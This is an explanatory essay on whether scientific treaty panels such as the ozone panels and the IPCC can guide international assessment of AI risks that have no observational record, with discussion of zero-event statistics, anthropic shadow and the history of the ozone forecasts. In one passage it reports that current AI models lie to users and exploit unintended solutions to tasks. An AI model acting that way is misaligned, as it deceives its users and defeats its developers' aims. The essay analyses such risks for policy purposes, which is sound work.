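# Scientific treaty panels and the assessment of AI risks that have no observational record

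## The treaty-panel analogy and the objection to it

A treaty panel is a body of scientists that assesses evidence for the parties to a treaty, or for states negotiating one. Its members gather the available research and data and report to governments where specialists agree and disagree. The governments then decide what to restrict and when. For example, the Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. Groups of seismologists advised the states negotiating a nuclear test ban on whether instruments could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

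People who want a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite scientific treaty panels as precedent. The main objection is that the ozone and seismic panels had measurements to work from, whereas an AI panel would have to judge systems that nobody has built.

### How panels advise

The model is older than either treaty. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace it to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. Its experts, nominated by 31 member states, evaluate sources of radiation, exposures and risks. The committee sets no standards and enforces no rules, so it depends on others to act on its findings. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use them to shape their own standards and rules. Velasco and colleagues argue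 that separating evaluation from rule-making kept the committee neutral and preserved trust in it through periods of geopolitical tension.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988, kept the separation and added government approval. Scientists write the long assessment from peer-reviewed literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This approval wins political support for the findings but slows the process. A full cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). The IPCC's founding mandate, quoted in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), covered elements that a future climate convention might include, so the IPCC too began by advising states that had no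 treaty yet.

### Why treaty proposals cite panels

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and as far as anyone knows no such system exists. Several groups have proposed that states agree not to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft text, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. The paper cites a public statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Someone would have to determine when scientists had reached that consensus, and a standing panel is the familiar way to do so.

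In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher lists the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for a superintelligence treaty, alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He says states have done comparable things before, to some extent, but that this does not make a superintelligence treaty normal or easy. In their written proposal, Scher and colleagues say precedent shows that states can put a mechanism into practice but does not guarantee that it will work for AI.

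Other designs give the scientists a separate body. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council to make the key political decisions and a commission to give scientific advice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals and then makes its own, lists scientific consensus among five processes that underpin such proposals. It cites Pouget and Dennis for the claim that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University goes further in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, calling technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms.

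The test-ban precedent also includes informal talks between scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It compares them with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western AI scientists meet.

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal for dealing with extinction risk from AI, puts political action before the science. Governments would first block superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to keep the block in place. A science that can measure intelligence comes in the last phase. States would therefore have to agree to the block without a panel's measurements, and the block would provide the time to make them.

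### The case for and against "an IPCC for AI"

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for a panel in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. They argued that lawmakers did not understand what they were about to regulate, and that an independent body should tell them which models exist, what those models can do and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, the body would do no research of its own and propose no policies, to avoid conflicts of interest. Most of the questions they wanted answered are about the present, and a panel could answer those by collecting data. The question of where models might be in three years calls for a forecast, but the article does not distinguish it from the others.

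Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), a group that included Schmidt and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their panel would begin as a pure fact-finding exercise with no regulatory authority, and would help produce agreed metrics where none existed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also wanted an IPCC-like body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes giving the job to a machine-learning conference, with the IPCC's process as the guide.

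In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) name the ozone panel and the IPCC as models for a "Commission on Frontier AI". They argue that some challenges from advanced AI may require international action before the risks materialise, and that states struggle to prepare while experts do not agree on where AI development is heading. They think the commission's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but are less sure that a commission with broad political membership could reach a consensus.

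The most hostile response came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Its senior fellow James Broughel attacked Schmidt's idea in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats critics' charges that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments stack the author teams with ideological allies. The article also warns that an AI panel could expand from assessing models to approving them before they reach the market.

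Others think that the IPCC errs in the opposite direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on the subject saw the appeal of an IPCC-like structure but noted that its consensus rule exposes it to governments with an interest in low estimates. They said the IPCC's outputs have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Pouget and colleagues mention a similar accusation. These critics and CEI disagree about the direction of the bias, but both blame the influence of governments. An AI panel would also face pressure from developers, who have commercial reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks.

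Some proposals would change the treaty-panel model rather than accept or reject it. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a UN University paper, says that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" to frontier AI. Pouget and colleagues propose that a UN process, with governments closely involved, report every few years on a broad range of AI issues, while independent scientists publish a narrower annual assessment of the risks from advanced systems. The UN has since created a panel that reports every year.

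### The objection as an argument

A panel could address many of these complaints by changing its rules, for example to shorten its assessment cycle, bar conflicts of interest or give governments no say over the text. But no rule can supply measurements that do not exist, so the evidence objection threatens the analogy itself.

Much of the material for this objection comes from people who want a panel. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that climate scientists can use large datasets and complex models to predict outcomes, while AI researchers have not agreed on any way to forecast far ahead. Several of the best-known forecasts come from surveys of experts, whose estimates of when AI will reach given performance levels can differ by decades or even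 centuries. Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the IPCC assessment they use for comparison drew on 14,000 scientific papers. In a footnote they add that an AI panel on the IPCC model would have government-nominated experts without a discipline as robust as climate science to protect them from political interests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews literature that contrasts the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 with the present lack of international consensus on AI risks.

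Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. The ozone and seismic panels had authority because they worked from measured data.
2. The gravest AI risks come from systems that nobody has built, so no such data exist.
3. Nothing else can give a panel comparable authority.
4. So the analogy between those panels and an AI panel fails where it matters most.

In the sense relevant to this argument, a panel has authority when governments with opposed interests accept its findings, even those they dislike, as a starting point for negotiation.

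### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 is a causal claim about history. An observational record consists of measurements of the harmful event itself, or of the system that would cause it, from which someone can estimate a frequency or a trend. UN risk assessment usually begins with data of some kind. Fournier-Tombs sorts the UN's methods into four approaches according to who collects the data and who analyses them. They range from global assessments such as the IPCC's to a five-level food insecurity scale that can trigger intervention when a country passes level 2. All four depend on there being data to collect.

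The premise would still be wrong if the ozone or seismic panels reached conclusions that governments acted on before anyone had measured the harm, or from very few measurements. The record alone could not then explain their authority. A better explanation of that authority would also count against the premise. Velasco and colleagues attribute the radiation committee's standing to its tight focus, stable UN funding, clear reporting lines and lack of regulatory power. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that too much government involvement compromises a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. To the extent that a panel's authority comes from such arrangements, an AI panel can copy them.

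The claim that no data exist (premise 2) holds if read narrowly. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a record of humanity's destruction would come too late for any panel to use. The premise fails if a panel can use observations of other things, such as precursors or analogues, to estimate a frequency or trend relevant to the unbuilt system. A precursor is an event or behaviour observed in an existing system that specialists consider an early or weaker form of the feared one. An analogue is a different event that shares part of the mechanism, as a large wildfire does with a burning city.

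Precursors of AI risks are easy to find. Scher and colleagues cite current models that lie to their users and exploit unintended solutions to their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. But they expect far tougher problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the precursors show that a problem exists but not how large it will become, which would weaken premise 2 without overturning it.

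A proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a treaty regulates in place of the one that matters, does not fill the gap either. Scher and colleagues choose the amount of computation used in training as their proxy, because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developers train it. Inspectors can check that amount, but it is not a record of how dangerous the AI is.

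Premise 3, that nothing else could confer authority, is the most important premise and the most vulnerable, because one good counterexample would refute it. Several methods might provide one. Scientists can break a feared outcome into causal steps and estimate each, calculate a limit on how bad it could be, or combine specialists' probability judgments by a structured procedure. They can also reason conditionally, using scenarios and projections. A scenario is an internally consistent set of assumptions about the future, and a projection is a result that follows if such assumptions hold. Scientists can use both without claiming to predict what will happen.

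In a counterexample, scientists would have applied one of these methods to an event that nobody had observed, and governments would have accepted the result. The method would also have to work for AI, where the supporting science is much younger. Pouget and colleagues write that political interests can dilute a panel's findings when policymakers help draft them, and that the risk is greatest where uncertainty is greatest, as in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. This is a reason to expect difficulty, because a panel without an observational record would do much of its work under that kind of uncertainty.

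Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the most important task needs the authority that measurements give, and it may not. The OECD article suggests that a useful consensus "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know". The statement that Scher and colleagues cite also changes what a panel would have to establish. Under a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely, the burden of proof falls on those who claim safety, and the lack of an observational record counts against lifting the ban.

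An opponent of the treaty can reply that this argument assumes the ban is already in force. States must first decide that the danger justifies the burden of a ban, and the lack of an observational record weakens the case for adopting one. Scher and colleagues argue for adoption partly from expert opinion. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, and that no government should accept such a risk. Their argument therefore holds only if premise 3 is false, at least for expert probabilities.

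## What an observational record is and four ways it can be missing

An observational record can fall short in several ways, and each leaves a panel with different things to measure. Premise 2 of the objection, that no data exist on the gravest AI risks, reduces these cases to either having a record or lacking one.

To estimate how often an event happens, a scientist needs a count of the events and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. Statisticians call those occasions trials, and a trial might be one patient taking a drug or one reactor running for a year. The scientist also needs a reason to think that future trials will resemble past ones. Estimating a trend requires measurements over time instead of counts, and a reason to think that its causes will keep working in the same way.

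### Four cases

A reactor meltdown is a rare event in a system that people use every day. A panel can count the years that reactors have run, record how often pumps and control rods fail, and study accidents that operators narrowly avoided. Reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but meltdowns are still too few to give a precise rate.

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the Earth. No nuclear winter has ever happened, though the weapons that could cause one exist. A panel can count warheads, estimate how much of a city would burn and measure the smoke from other large fires. The risk depends on two probabilities with very different records. Decades without a nuclear war provide a record for estimating the chance of one in a given year, but they also mean there are no cases from which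 to estimate the chance that such a war would cause a winter.

Climate scientists have long series of measurements and a physical theory to explain them, but emissions are pushing the climate outside the range that instruments have recorded. Relationships that hold inside that range may not hold beyond it, and more data from inside the range cannot fully settle whether they do.

No superintelligence exists to examine, so there have been no trials of one and no events involving one. A panel can still measure what existing AI systems do, how they fail and how much computation went into training them. The value of those measurements depends on what superintelligence would be. If it would be a stronger version of today's models, a panel would have to extend a trend beyond its observed range, as in the climate case. If new dangers appear only above some level of capability, as Scher and colleagues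 expect, measurements from below that level could be falsely reassuring. Much of the disagreement about whether present systems are relevant evidence is over which of these descriptions is right.

### What a run of zero events can show

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* trials have passed without the event, the upper 95% confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

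*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a case in which radiologists gave 167 patients a new contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons about operations that have so far gone well.

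The rule also applies, though less neatly, to nuclear war. In the 81 years since 1945, no two states have fired nuclear weapons at each other. If each year is a trial, the upper bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of an exchange in the next 81 years would be about 95%. A rate a thousand times lower also fits the record. The record does count against very high rates, since at 10% a year the chance of 81 years without an exchange would be only about 1 in 5,000. The number of trials is also debatable. No exchange was possible until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and counting from then raises the bound to 3.9%.

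According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability. Years of nuclear peace are not independent, because leaders, weapons and alliances carry over from one year to the next. If good and bad years cluster, 81 years provide less information than 81 independent trials. In the extreme case where all the years of a decade share one outcome, the record contains only eight trials, and the exact bound on a single year's risk rises to 31%.

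The probability has not been constant either. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), the German nuclear engineer Wolf Häfele recalls that missile defences and missiles with several warheads complicated arguments about deterrence in the late 1960s. When the probability varies, 3.7% is roughly an upper bound on its past average. A one-in-three chance of war in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and almost none in any other year would fit the record about as well as a steady risk of 0.4% a year, but the two histories imply very different risks in the next crisis.

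A panel should also not report the upper bound as if it were the best estimate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when co-author Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule's upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% if they used their own best estimate of 1 in 14,000. Using the cautious rate therefore understated the chance that she was ill. They recommend reporting the whole range of plausible values and how likely each is.

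They use Bayesian statistics to do this. The calculation starts from a prior, which expresses how likely each value of *p* seemed before the trials. A convenient form is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and behaves as if someone had already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* events in *n* real trials, the parameters become *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior that drew on experience with the old agent, a similar drug. They found a 95% chance that *p* was below 0.11%. The rule gave 1.8%, and much of the difference came from what was known about the old agent.

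With no trials, the rule of three gives 3/0, which is undefined. The exact calculation gives no bound either, because (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is, so every probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with the evidence. In the Bayesian version, *r* and *n* are both zero, so the parameters stay at *a* and *b*, and the panel ends with the prior it started from.

Superintelligence and nuclear winter are both in this position. Neither has had a chance to happen, so the fact that neither has happened is not evidence that the risk is small or large. A panel would have to base any probability it gave on its reasons for the prior, such as physical theory or experience with similar systems.

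### Survivorship and the "anthropic shadow"

A long record without a catastrophe can also mislead if the catastrophe would have killed everyone who could keep the record, because observers can only find themselves in histories where it did not happen. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the past therefore understate the risk of the worst catastrophes.

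In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe has probability *P*, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, the catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and leaves survivors on 50 of them. With the 500 untouched planets, that leaves 550 where people can study the past, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have the catastrophe in their history. The true probability is 5.5 times that frequency. In general, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events certain to extinguish humanity, they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

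They apply this to a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any collider could reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find their planet intact however dangerous such collisions were. They favour evidence from elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, used the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation to estimate that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

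Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the whole correction. Thomas argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. Long survival is evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, because few planets survive for long where such catastrophes are common. But among survivors, the observed frequency tends to fall below the true one, as Ćirković and colleagues calculate. In Thomas's model, which runs over many generations, these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

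On this account, the factor of 5.5 is the wrong quantity for real survivors, who know roughly how many catastrophes there were and want to infer *P*. It describes how few past catastrophes survivors should expect if they already know *P*. Thomas compares the mistake to interpreting a negative medical test without considering how common the disease is.

Part of the shadow's appeal comes from a fishing analogy. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch gives no information about small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that an old planet still has observers is evidence about how dangerous it has been.

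The argument's main test is an imaginary Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies the Earth's history, finds no fatal eruption and infers that such eruptions are rare. Nobody would accuse her of survivorship bias. A human living at the same time can know all the same facts. He differs only in knowing that he is the human, and that seems to have no bearing on how often eruptions happen.

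Thomas admits that one step is open to dispute. It assumes that people should set their confidence in an outcome equal to its known chance, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence deny this. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument for the simple model, because it is hard to identify a mistake the Martian has made or anything the human knows that the Martian does not.

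This disagreement matters little for an AI panel. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and if *Q* were 0.9, the correction factor could not exceed 1.11. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of trials for survivorship to distort. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about hazards that humans create. If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but not about superintelligence.

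### Trans-science, hypotheticality and Knightian uncertainty

Nuclear engineers faced the same limits half a century ago. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but cannot answer with it.

His best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by 0.5%. This mattered because standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for parts of the population. But detecting such a small rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence. At 60% confidence, it would still take 195 million.

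Weinberg's other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers drew a tree of the failures that could lead to one and combined the known failure rates of the parts to estimate the risk at around one accident in 10 million years of running a reactor. Weinberg thought such figures suspect, partly because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if there were no accidents in that time, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of three accidents in 10 million reactor-years, three times the estimate.

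Weinberg also describes obstacles other than cost. Some subjects, above all individual people, vary too much to predict reliably, yet President Kennedy had to estimate how Khrushchev would behave in the Cuban missile crisis. Other questions depend on values. Weinberg advised scientists to make clear where science ends. He thought neither side in the dispute over low-dose radiation had been willing to say that the question was unresolvable. Engineers could sometimes make such a question less pressing. By the time he wrote, they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, much closer to zero, where every scientist would agree there was no danger.

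Häfele thought some tests would be unacceptable even with unlimited money. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his words, "it is not acceptable to learn reactor safety by trial and error." They can test the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately, but to draw conclusions about the whole plant they must assume they know how the parts interact. A test of an entire plant avoids that assumption, but shows only that one plant worked at one time and place. Extra safety systems can make the remaining risk as small as desired, but can't eliminate it. Häfele called the domain of this remaining risk "hypotheticality", and held that arguments within it must remain inconclusive. He extended the idea to human effects on the climate and to nuclear war.

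He suggested two ways of coping. One was "embedding", which means comparing a new risk with those people already live with. For example, routine operation of a nuclear plant exposed people to less than 5 millirems a year, against an average of 120 from natural sources. This works for radiation because there is a natural baseline, but it is hard to see what the baseline for superintelligence would be. The other was formal debate, modeled on public licensing hearings, where deadlines and opponents force each side to be specific. He thought the arms-control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been worthwhile even without a treaty, because each side came to understand the other's reasoning. A treaty panel could produce the same kind of understanding without an observational record.

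The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate a probability, as with dice, or estimate it from a large group of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, where people still make estimates but have no frequency to check them against.

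The three ideas overlap, but a case can fit one without fitting the others. Weinberg's mouse experiment is trans-scientific but not uncertain in Knight's sense, because laboratory mice are much alike and anyone who could afford 8 billion of them would get an answer. The experiment would not endanger the public, so Häfele's objection does not apply either. Kennedy's guess about Khrushchev was uncertain in Knight's sense, because no large group of similar crises existed. All three obstacles apply to superintelligence. No budget could pay for a trial today, a trial might be unacceptable if it became possible, and specialists do not agree on which past cases it resembles.

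Weinberg wanted scientists to mark the boundary of their knowledge and then accept that the public would join the argument, though he thought scientists could still bring some discipline to it. Häfele gave them the further task of designing the debate itself. On a strict reading of Knight's distinction, a panel should not publish a probability for superintelligence, because there is no group of cases to base it on. A Bayesian would answer that a probability can express a degree of belief without such a group. The updating formula allows this, but with no trials the result reflects only the judgement that went in. A panel that published such a figure would need to state whose judgement it was and the reasons for it.

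## Ozone panels: forecasts first, measurements later

The ozone panels had some evidence to work from, but for over a decade they had no accepted measurement of the harm they were forecasting. Governments acted without waiting for one. In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, as aerosol propellants. In September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol. Proof that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone over Antarctica, and good evidence of a decline elsewhere, came in the six months after the signing.

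### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed a five-step process by which CFCs would thin the ozone layer.

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not dissolve in rain, so they accumulate there for decades.
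2. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine atom is free again and attacks another ozone molecule.

Because the cycle leaves the chlorine unchanged, a little of it can destroy a great deal of ozone. Cicerone writes in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, that if the cycle repeats 10,000 times, a gas present at one part per billion can control another present at ten parts per million.

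The cycle stops when chlorine ends up in a stable "reservoir" molecule. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and chlorine monoxide reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither product attacks ozone, but other reactions later release the chlorine. Ozone loss therefore depends on how much chlorine is in reservoirs at any time, which was very hard to calculate.

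Molina and Rowland reasoned from laboratory chemistry and one measurement by James Lovelock. He had found about as much CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, over the Atlantic as industry had ever released, so almost nothing could be removing it. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. According to *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in the magazine *Reason*, the two chemists predicted that ozone would decline by 7 to 13% over the next hundred years.

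### Why the forecasts kept changing

Between 1976 and 1984, the Academy published four forecasts of how far total ozone would eventually fall if CFC emissions continued at a constant rate. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California made the same kind of calculation almost every year, using the latest chemistry. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues reviewed the Livermore results in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international ozone assessment. The table shows these results beside the Academy's figures. The assumed emission rates differ slightly.

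| Year | Academy's forecast of ozone loss | Livermore model's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | – | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% | – |
| 1977 | – | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | – | 5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% | – |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | – | 7% |

The American aerosol ban of 1978 followed a forecast of around 7% ozone loss. A year later the Academy had more than doubled its forecast, and by 1984 it had cut the new forecast by at least three quarters.

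Johnston and colleagues trace most of these changes to revised rates for reactions of hydrogen compounds, rather than of chlorine. The hydrogen reactions determine how much hydroxyl (OH) the stratosphere contains. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so a model with more hydroxyl gives a larger ozone loss from CFCs. Hydroxyl also converts nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone in a separate catalytic cycle, into inactive nitric acid. The forecasts for another supposed threat, nitrogen oxides from a proposed fleet of high-flying aircraft, therefore moved in the opposite direction. In the Livermore model, the aircraft would have removed 10% of the ozone with 1974 chemistry, added 4% with 1978 chemistry, and removed 7% with 1981 chemistry.

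Cicerone lists five changes in the data after 1979 that together lowered the forecast of ozone loss from CFCs. Four were faster rates for reactions of hydroxyl with other molecules, and the fifth was a slower rate for the breakup of peroxynitric acid by sunlight. None of these reactions involves chlorine. The revisions lowered the calculated amount of chlorine monoxide below 30 kilometres, which brought the models closer to balloon measurements. Cicerone still expected the estimates to keep rising and falling. Nobody had yet detected chlorine nitrate or several other molecules in the atmosphere, although the forecasts depended on them.

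National panels disagreed about the significance of such numbers. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that, at about the time the Academy was raising its forecast to 16.5%, a British government study described them as being of doubtful significance. An ozone committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had new reports from both countries when it met in Paris in November 1979. There was no ozone treaty yet, so the committee, like the early IPCC, was assessing evidence for states that had made no commitments.

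Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much errors in the reaction rates could change the result. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran its model 329 times, drawing each rate at random from its range of experimental error. At current emissions the average loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so a loss close to zero was quite possible. The team then discarded every run that disagreed with measured concentrations of three gases at an altitude of 25 kilometres. The remaining 125 runs had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. These measurements narrowed the forecast before anyone had measured the loss itself.

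The forecasts also depended on other gases. If methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide kept rising and CFC emissions stayed slightly below their then-current level, the simpler models predicted anything from a 3.5% loss of ozone to a tiny gain. But if CFC emissions doubled, or chlorine reached 15 parts per billion, those models predicted losses of 3 to 12% regardless of changes in the other gases. With CFC emissions growing at 3% a year, the predicted loss reached 10% after 70 years and was still accelerating. The evidence for limiting growth in CFC emissions was therefore stronger than the evidence that existing emissions would do much harm.

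The forecast of large losses at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where the chemistry is simpler, changed little while the forecast totals went up and down. For sustained emissions at the 1980 rate, all the models put the local loss at 60 to 80%. "No serious doubt at all exists on this point," Cicerone wrote. One satellite analysis had already reported a fall of nearly 9% at that height between 1971 and 1977, but specialists were unsure how stable the instrument had been. Total ozone, which determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground, showed no clear decline.

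### The Antarctic hole and the Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and sharing information. They could not agree on controls for CFCs. At the time, the Academy's most recent forecast of ozone loss was also its lowest.

Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, a station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure total ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The October average at Halley had been around 300 units in the station's early years, starting in 1957, and had dropped to about 200 by 1984. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had also measured ozone over the region, but its processing software flagged values below 180 units as suspect because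 nobody expected ozone to fall that far. NASA later confirmed from the satellite data that the loss extended across Antarctica.

Farman's team blamed chlorine for the ozone losses it reported. Johnston and colleagues put those losses at 5 to 30%, depending on the season, and noted that one of their models gave a loss of only 2 to 3% at the South Pole. They thought it was too early to do more than recommend close attention to the finding.

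By 1986 scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation for the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine might be reacting on the surfaces of cloud particles. Changing winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below. Or the recent peak in solar activity might have produced extra nitrogen oxides. An American expedition to McMurdo Station that year found unusually high levels of chlorine compounds, which supported the first explanation but did not settle the dispute.

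NASA and its partners then flew two research aircraft into the region from Punta Arenas, Chile, between mid-August and late September 1987. One carried an instrument for measuring chlorine monoxide at the altitude where the ozone was disappearing. On the flight of 16 September, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft entered the cold, isolated air over Antarctica, and ozone fell almost in step. Delegates in Montreal adopted the Protocol the same day, about two weeks before the scientists announced their first findings.

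The negotiators therefore could not have relied on an established cause for the hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that they did not discuss Antarctica and worked from the global models. In April 1987, modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, to run the same control options through their different models, and found broad agreement. This is the best evidence that the forecasts had authority as defined here. The European Community had resisted the deep cuts that the United States wanted, but both sides could now bargain from the same results.

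The Protocol's terms support Benedick's account. They froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998, with a delay for developing countries. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long, their concentration would have kept rising for decades even if emissions were halved. Halving made sense as a response to the slow global ozone loss that models predicted, but it would have been far too weak if CFCs were already known to cause the Antarctic hole.

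The hole may still have influenced the politics. It was in the news throughout the negotiations, and ministers did not need an agreed explanation to find it alarming. Industry's position also mattered, since DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Nobody can say how far the delegates would have gone on the models alone, but they had no accepted measurement of global ozone loss and no agreed cause for the hole.

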